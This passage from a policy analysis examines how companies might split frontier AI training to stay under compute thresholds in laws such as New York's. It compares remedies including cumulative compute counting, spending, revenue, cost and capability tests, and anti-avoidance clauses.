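The lower end is below the American threshold, so A and B could dispute whether they had passed it at all. If their errors are independent, they will often partly cancel out. Combining errors of 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ in the standard way gives:

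√(2.1² + 1.8²) × 10²⁵ ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵

The total would then probably be between 1.02 × 10²⁶ and 1.58 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold even at the lower end. But the errors won't cancel if both companies used the same method and it was wrong in the same direction for both.

An outsider's estimate is much less precise. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model that took 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as low as 5.9 × 10²⁵ or as high as 2.9 × 10²⁶. Such estimates are good enough for choosing which companies to examine more closely, but too uncertain to prove that a model passed the threshold.

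When a total is close to the threshold, the regulator should ask for chip records and token counts and calculate the compute by both standard methods. If the answer is still unclear, the law needs a default. It could presume that the duties apply unless the partners can show that they stayed below the threshold, since they hold the records. Partners that had made a reasonable estimate shouldn't have to pay a fine for the earlier period.

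### Partners in different countries

If A trains its checkpoint abroad and B sells the finished model in New York, the state's law still covers the model, because it applies to any frontier model at least partly in use there. A's records would be harder to get than B's. New York's courts can order B to hand over documents, but A may have no office or property in the United States, and its own country's laws may forbid it to cooperate.

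Seferis and Fist regard the need for international agreement as the main obstacle to sharing cloud records. The United States, the EU and China would have to agree on what cloud companies report and who receives it, which is more a political problem than a technical one. Securities regulators already have a similar agreement, dating from 2002, that lets more than 120 authorities ask one another for bank and brokerage records. AI regulators have no such agreement for compute records.

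A smaller step would be for American states to share the AI safety reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange these confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's law already allows its AI office to pass incident reports and risk summaries to other governments. These documents don't have to name partners or give compute totals, so sharing them would help find or prove a collaboration only if states started collecting that information.

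In the meantime, a regulator could rely on whichever partner it can reach. The law could require B to obtain A's compute figure before releasing the model in New York, or accept the duties of a frontier developer. That would be reasonable if A had given B the checkpoint privately, but too harsh on a company that had downloaded a public model from a foreign developer and could not get the figure.

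Regulators also need suitable staff. In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that New York's AI office had just hired its first full-time employee and would hire more. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks, so it can draw on people who know how to trace payments. New York's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks.

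The European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts, whose expertise is probably mostly in model safety. But tracing a collaboration requires people who can compare contracts, accounts and training logs, and a small office might have to hire them case by case.

### Presumptions, notices and safe harbours

A presumption would make an unwritten plan easier to prove. Britain's Takeover Code presumes that companies in the same group act in concert unless someone shows otherwise. An AI law could presume that A and B are joint developers if B continued training from a checkpoint that A had not released to the public. The companies could rebut this by showing that A had offered the same checkpoint to many buyers on ordinary terms. It is sensible to put this burden on them because they have the contracts and messages.

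A regulator can apply a presumption only to a project it knows about, so a law could require companies to notify it of any agreement to develop a large model together, including who the partners are and how much compute they expect to use. Investors who have to disclose a stake of more than 5% already have to describe their agreements about the shares and attach the written ones. Most of the companies that filed a similar notice for AI would be honest ones, but if the regulator found an agreement that the partners hadn't reported, it could penalise them for that without having to prove why they had divided the work.

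Companies would worry about their trade secrets, so the notices should be confidential. The Commission's procedural rules offer one way to protect those secrets in a dispute. When a company facing a fine asks to see the Commission's file, the Commission can restrict sensitive documents to the company's outside lawyers and experts. B could then defend itself without its own engineers learning how A trains models.

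Safe harbours would reassure companies that have no joint project. A law could state that none of the following is enough to make companies joint developers:

- downloading a model that anyone can obtain
- renting computing power on ordinary commercial terms
- licensing a finished model that many customers use
- sharing the results of safety tests

These protections shouldn't cover companies that also have a private plan. The US Securities and Exchange Commission drew a similar distinction in 2023 guidance, which explained that investors don't form a group merely by exchanging views about a company. But an investor might form one by telling others about its upcoming disclosure so that they would buy shares first. By the same reasoning, B could safely download A's checkpoint after A published it, but not if A had told B about it months earlier so that B could prepare to finish the model.

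Some arrangements won't fit any list. A company could describe its plans to the regulator and ask for a ruling before training starts. The regulator would have to answer quickly, perhaps within 30 days, because large training runs depend on chips that companies reserve in advance. If A and B described their arrangement accurately and the regulator told them they were separate developers, it shouldn't be able to fine them later for relying on that answer.

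## Other rules that could close the same gap

Partners can escape a compute threshold because the law counts each company's compute separately. Legislators could close this gap without counting the partners as one developer by basing the duties on the whole model's compute, on a company's spending or revenue, or on the model's abilities. Each choice gives a different result for A and B, whose shares of 7 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP total 1.3 × 10²⁶.

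### Counting all the compute behind the model

The most direct alternative is to count all of a model's training compute, whoever supplied it, and put the duties on whoever trains it last or releases it. If company B finished training a checkpoint from its partner, B would owe the duties for the resulting model. The regulator wouldn't need to prove that the companies had a contract or a common plan, and B would owe the same duties if it had downloaded the checkpoint from a stranger. The EU's cumulative count works much the same way.

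Such a rule has to ignore small modifications, or thousands of people would become developers of large models. At the end of 2024, one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. They recommend counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They take the figure from earlier research on a model called Chinchilla. Under its scaling law, the smallest reliably detectable improvement, 2%, takes roughly 14.4% more compute:

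0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

B's compute is 86% of A's, so it would count. If A had used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B 1.3 × 10²⁵, B's compute would be about 14% of A's, which is too little to count, although the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶. The gap is narrow, since the total can't exceed 1.15 × 10²⁶ this way. But no percentage is entirely safe. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a finding that one method greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1–1% of the original compute.

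They propose two rules for distillation. One would cover any student model whose teacher had passed the threshold, even if the teacher was never released. The other would make the American threshold for students ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. If A trains a teacher with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B trains a student with 3 × 10²⁵, only the lower threshold covers B's model. That result depends on the tenfold figure. If distillation saved only 60% of the compute, the equivalent threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵, and B's student would be below it.

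Adding the teacher model's compute to the student's would avoid estimating the compute saved by training on the teacher's outputs. But if a teacher had passed the threshold, every small company that trained a model on its outputs could become a frontier developer. A law could limit this by counting the teacher's compute only when its maker was a partner in the student's development, but the law would then have to define "partner".

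Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for models that a developer enlarges by adding parameters, or even 2 × 10²⁵ to allow for the largest compute savings in their sources. These lower thresholds would also apply to a company working alone. They correct for methods that save compute, which a collective definition doesn't.

Counting the whole model has two main drawbacks. B has to find out how much compute went into the checkpoint, which may be impossible if a stranger made it. The rule also leaves A without duties, even if A planned the model with B and will share the profits. The partners could have a company with no assets finish the training and release the model. To hold A responsible as well, the law would still need a collective definition to identify the companies that developed the model together, but it would use that definition to assign duties instead of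 to count compute.

### Annual spending on AI

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and they say a law could count spending on compute alone.

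One of their reasons is that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more compute while it responds. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although SB 1047's threshold almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Regulators would also have to settle many technical questions, such as whether to count failed training runs or learning that continues after release. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

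Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers come from how a company operates. An employee might sabotage its security systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method. A law that covers the whole company can deal with these risks without requiring regulators to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

At Jack Clark's rate, A and B's model costs $91–130 million, far below $1 billion. If the companies do little other AI research, the spending test doesn't cover them even when it adds their budgets together. Large laboratories that each already spend more than $1 billion a year have duties however they divide the model. The test therefore removes the incentive to split for the largest developers, which had little to gain from splitting anyway, but doesn't cover the medium-sized companies that are more likely to try it.

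Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept much of that gap because they want regulators to focus on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. They concede that less advanced models could one day be dangerous enough to need other rules.

They also recognise that a developer could divide its research budget among several companies. Their answer is that American law already has ways to deal with this:

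- A court can "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners.
- A bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat businesses that are separate on paper as one employer.
- Banking regulators can look at who controls a company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. That is convincing for a developer that divides its budget among subsidiaries. But these methods are mostly designed for companies with common owners or managers, so they may not help with two independent laboratories that each spend $600 million on a joint project. The paper mentions "related entities acting in concert" in its conclusion but not in its sample definition.

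A spending law would therefore still need a collective definition and would have to specify which spending to combine. Suppose company A spends $700 million a year on AI research and company B spends $600 million, and each total includes $50 million for a shared model. Adding their whole budgets gives $1.3 billion, so a fairly small joint project would bring both companies under the law. Adding only what they spend on the shared model gives $100 million, so the law would cover neither. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it applies to one model at a time.

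### Revenue

Size thresholds are common in American law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which receive closer supervision. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for a similar threshold for AI, based on revenue. They wrote the article for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would benefit if the law exempted them. The firm's interest is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it has some merit.

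Appenzeller and Perault argue that companies with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, while a start-up may spend heavily on training before it earns much. They also think development costs are too hard to attribute when several companies contribute to a model. For example, if one developer spends $10 million on fine-tuning and relies on data that cost another developer $40 million, it isn't obvious how much the first has spent. This problem is easier to solve for partners like A and B, who can agree to exchange their figures, than for freely available models, which Casper and colleagues would exempt.

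The effect of a revenue threshold depends on the amount. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal for setting it at $5 million, which would include many start-ups. They think a Texas proposal of $100 billion would still separate start-ups from larger companies. If A and B each have $300 million in revenue, both exceed the Colorado threshold but not the Texas one. The state laws use $500 million as the test for heavier duties, which A and B would meet only if the law adds their revenues together. The Texas threshold would exempt even a company with $20 billion in revenue, regardless of what it trained.

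Revenue also comes too late to be a reliable trigger, since a laboratory could train a dangerous model, or have it stolen, before selling anything. A new joint company would have no revenue at first either, so a revenue test would need to count the partners' revenues together. It would also need some other test to exclude large companies that don't develop advanced AI. A revenue test seems more useful for deciding how heavy a developer's duties should be than for finding the models that need attention.

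### A separate cost threshold

Casper and colleagues would keep the compute threshold and add a separate one for cost, so a developer that passed either would have duties. Cost and compute can differ widely. Data written by people, for example, uses no compute but costs much more than data generated by a model, which may use a lot.

A cost threshold is particularly useful when a company buys services from outside. Suppose the threshold is $100 million, and B spends $50 million on its own training and $60 million on answers from a competitor's model to use as training data. B may not know how much compute the competitor used, but its invoices show that it spent $110 million in total.

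For A and B's joint model, the result depends on how B pays A for the checkpoint. B's own training costs $42–60 million. If B also pays A $60 million in cash, its total is $102–120 million, and it passes the threshold alone. If A takes a share of later revenue instead, neither company passes alone. A cost threshold therefore covers some partners that pay each other, but it needs a collective definition to cover those that share revenue. Even with that definition, A and B's joint cost of $91–130 million might be below the threshold.

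Adding a cost test can also make a law narrower. *Legal Considerations* explains that a law covers fewer models if they have to meet both thresholds than if either one is enough. The final version of SB 1047 covered a model only if it met both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million. If the price of compute fell by half, A and B's model would cost about $46–65 million, and the bill wouldn't cover it even if they counted as one developer. The model would still meet the compute threshold in the proposal by Casper and colleagues.

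Deciding which costs to count is difficult. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. For a small model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on another model's reasoning, they estimate that the final run cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. These are rough figures from critics of cost thresholds, but they show how much a model's measured cost depends on the accounting rules.

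Casper and colleagues don't fully settle this either. They exclude human labour from development, but they give human-written data as an example of a high cost. A detailed standard would have to specify whether wages count. Otherwise a company could lower its official cost by hiring writers instead of buying the same data from a vendor.

### What the model can do

Legislators could also base the duties on a model's capabilities. The case for this is strong, because capabilities are closer to what worries legislators than compute or money are. If A and B's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the duties would apply whether one company or ten had built it. The same test would cover a distilled or enlarged model without anyone having to estimate the compute saved.

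It would also account for inference, the compute a model uses to answer a request. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing thresholds don't count inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute per request can have about the same effect as using 100 times as much training compute, though they note that this makes every answer more expensive.

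A law could define the required level of ability by a fixed standard. A May 2024 version of SB 1047 did this by including models likely to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. If better methods are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, A's 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been enough to reach that standard about five months later, and 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been enough after 27 months. A fixed standard therefore covers more companies as methods improve.

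Alternatively, the standard could rise as the best models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. A rising standard can keep the law focused on a small group of models, but an older model would eventually leave that group even though it was no less dangerous.

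The main objection is that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful because the public relies on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, before anyone has tested for them, and experts disagree about how to measure some of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that imperfect substitutes such as compute are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

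The law could use compute to decide which models developers must test, and capabilities to decide which need further safeguards. *Beyond Training* supports a similar role for compute thresholds, as a first screen. If the law required independent tests above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, A and B would each exceed that lower threshold on their own. But four partners that used 2 × 10²⁵ each would all stay below it, even though their model used 8 × 10²⁵ in total. To cover such a model, the law would have to count the model's total compute or treat the partners as one developer.

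### A general anti-avoidance clause

A legislature could keep counting companies separately but let the regulator disregard any arrangement made mainly to escape the law. One model is the "economic substance" test, which has been in the US tax code since 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving tax.

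With such a clause, legislators don't have to predict every scheme. It could cover partners that used a company without assets to finish their model, or that waited seven months to avoid a six-month look-back period. It could also cover a developer that created several subsidiaries to divide its research budget.

But the clause would miss partners with a genuine business reason to work together, such as a shortage of chips. Motives are often mixed. B might have needed A's chips and also wanted to stay below the threshold. If the clause applied only when avoidance was the *main* purpose, companies could easily defeat it with a plausible business plan. Extending it to cases where avoidance was *one of* the main purposes would catch more schemes, but companies would find it harder to predict when it applied.

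The clause should also permit some ways of avoiding the duties. A company that stops training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid them has built a smaller model, which the law allows. If the regulator could treat that as evasion, companies would not know how much compute they could use before the duties applied.

To limit the uncertainty, the law could let the regulator impose duties only from the date of its decision and reserve fines for partners that hid the arrangement. The law would also have to specify what happens once the regulator disregards the arrangement, most obviously by treating the partners as one developer and adding up their compute. The clause would therefore be most useful as a supplement to a collective definition.

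### Which rules still need a collective definition

Only the rules based on the whole model or its capabilities can cover A and B's model without anyone having to decide whether the companies are partners. Even those rules need a way to identify A if legislators want A to share the duties. The thresholds in the table are $1 billion for spending, $500 million for revenue and $100 million for cost.

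| Rule | When it covers A and B's model | Is a collective definition still necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| All compute behind the model | always | only to give A duties too |
| Annual spending | if A or B spends enough overall | yes, to combine partners' spending |
| Revenue | if A or B earns enough | yes, to combine partners' revenue |
| Independent cost threshold | if B's own costs, including payments to A, are high enough | yes, if the partners share revenue instead |
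| Capabilities | if the model reaches the required level | only to give A duties too |
| Anti-avoidance clause | if the companies divided the work mainly to escape the law | yes, for partners with other reasons |
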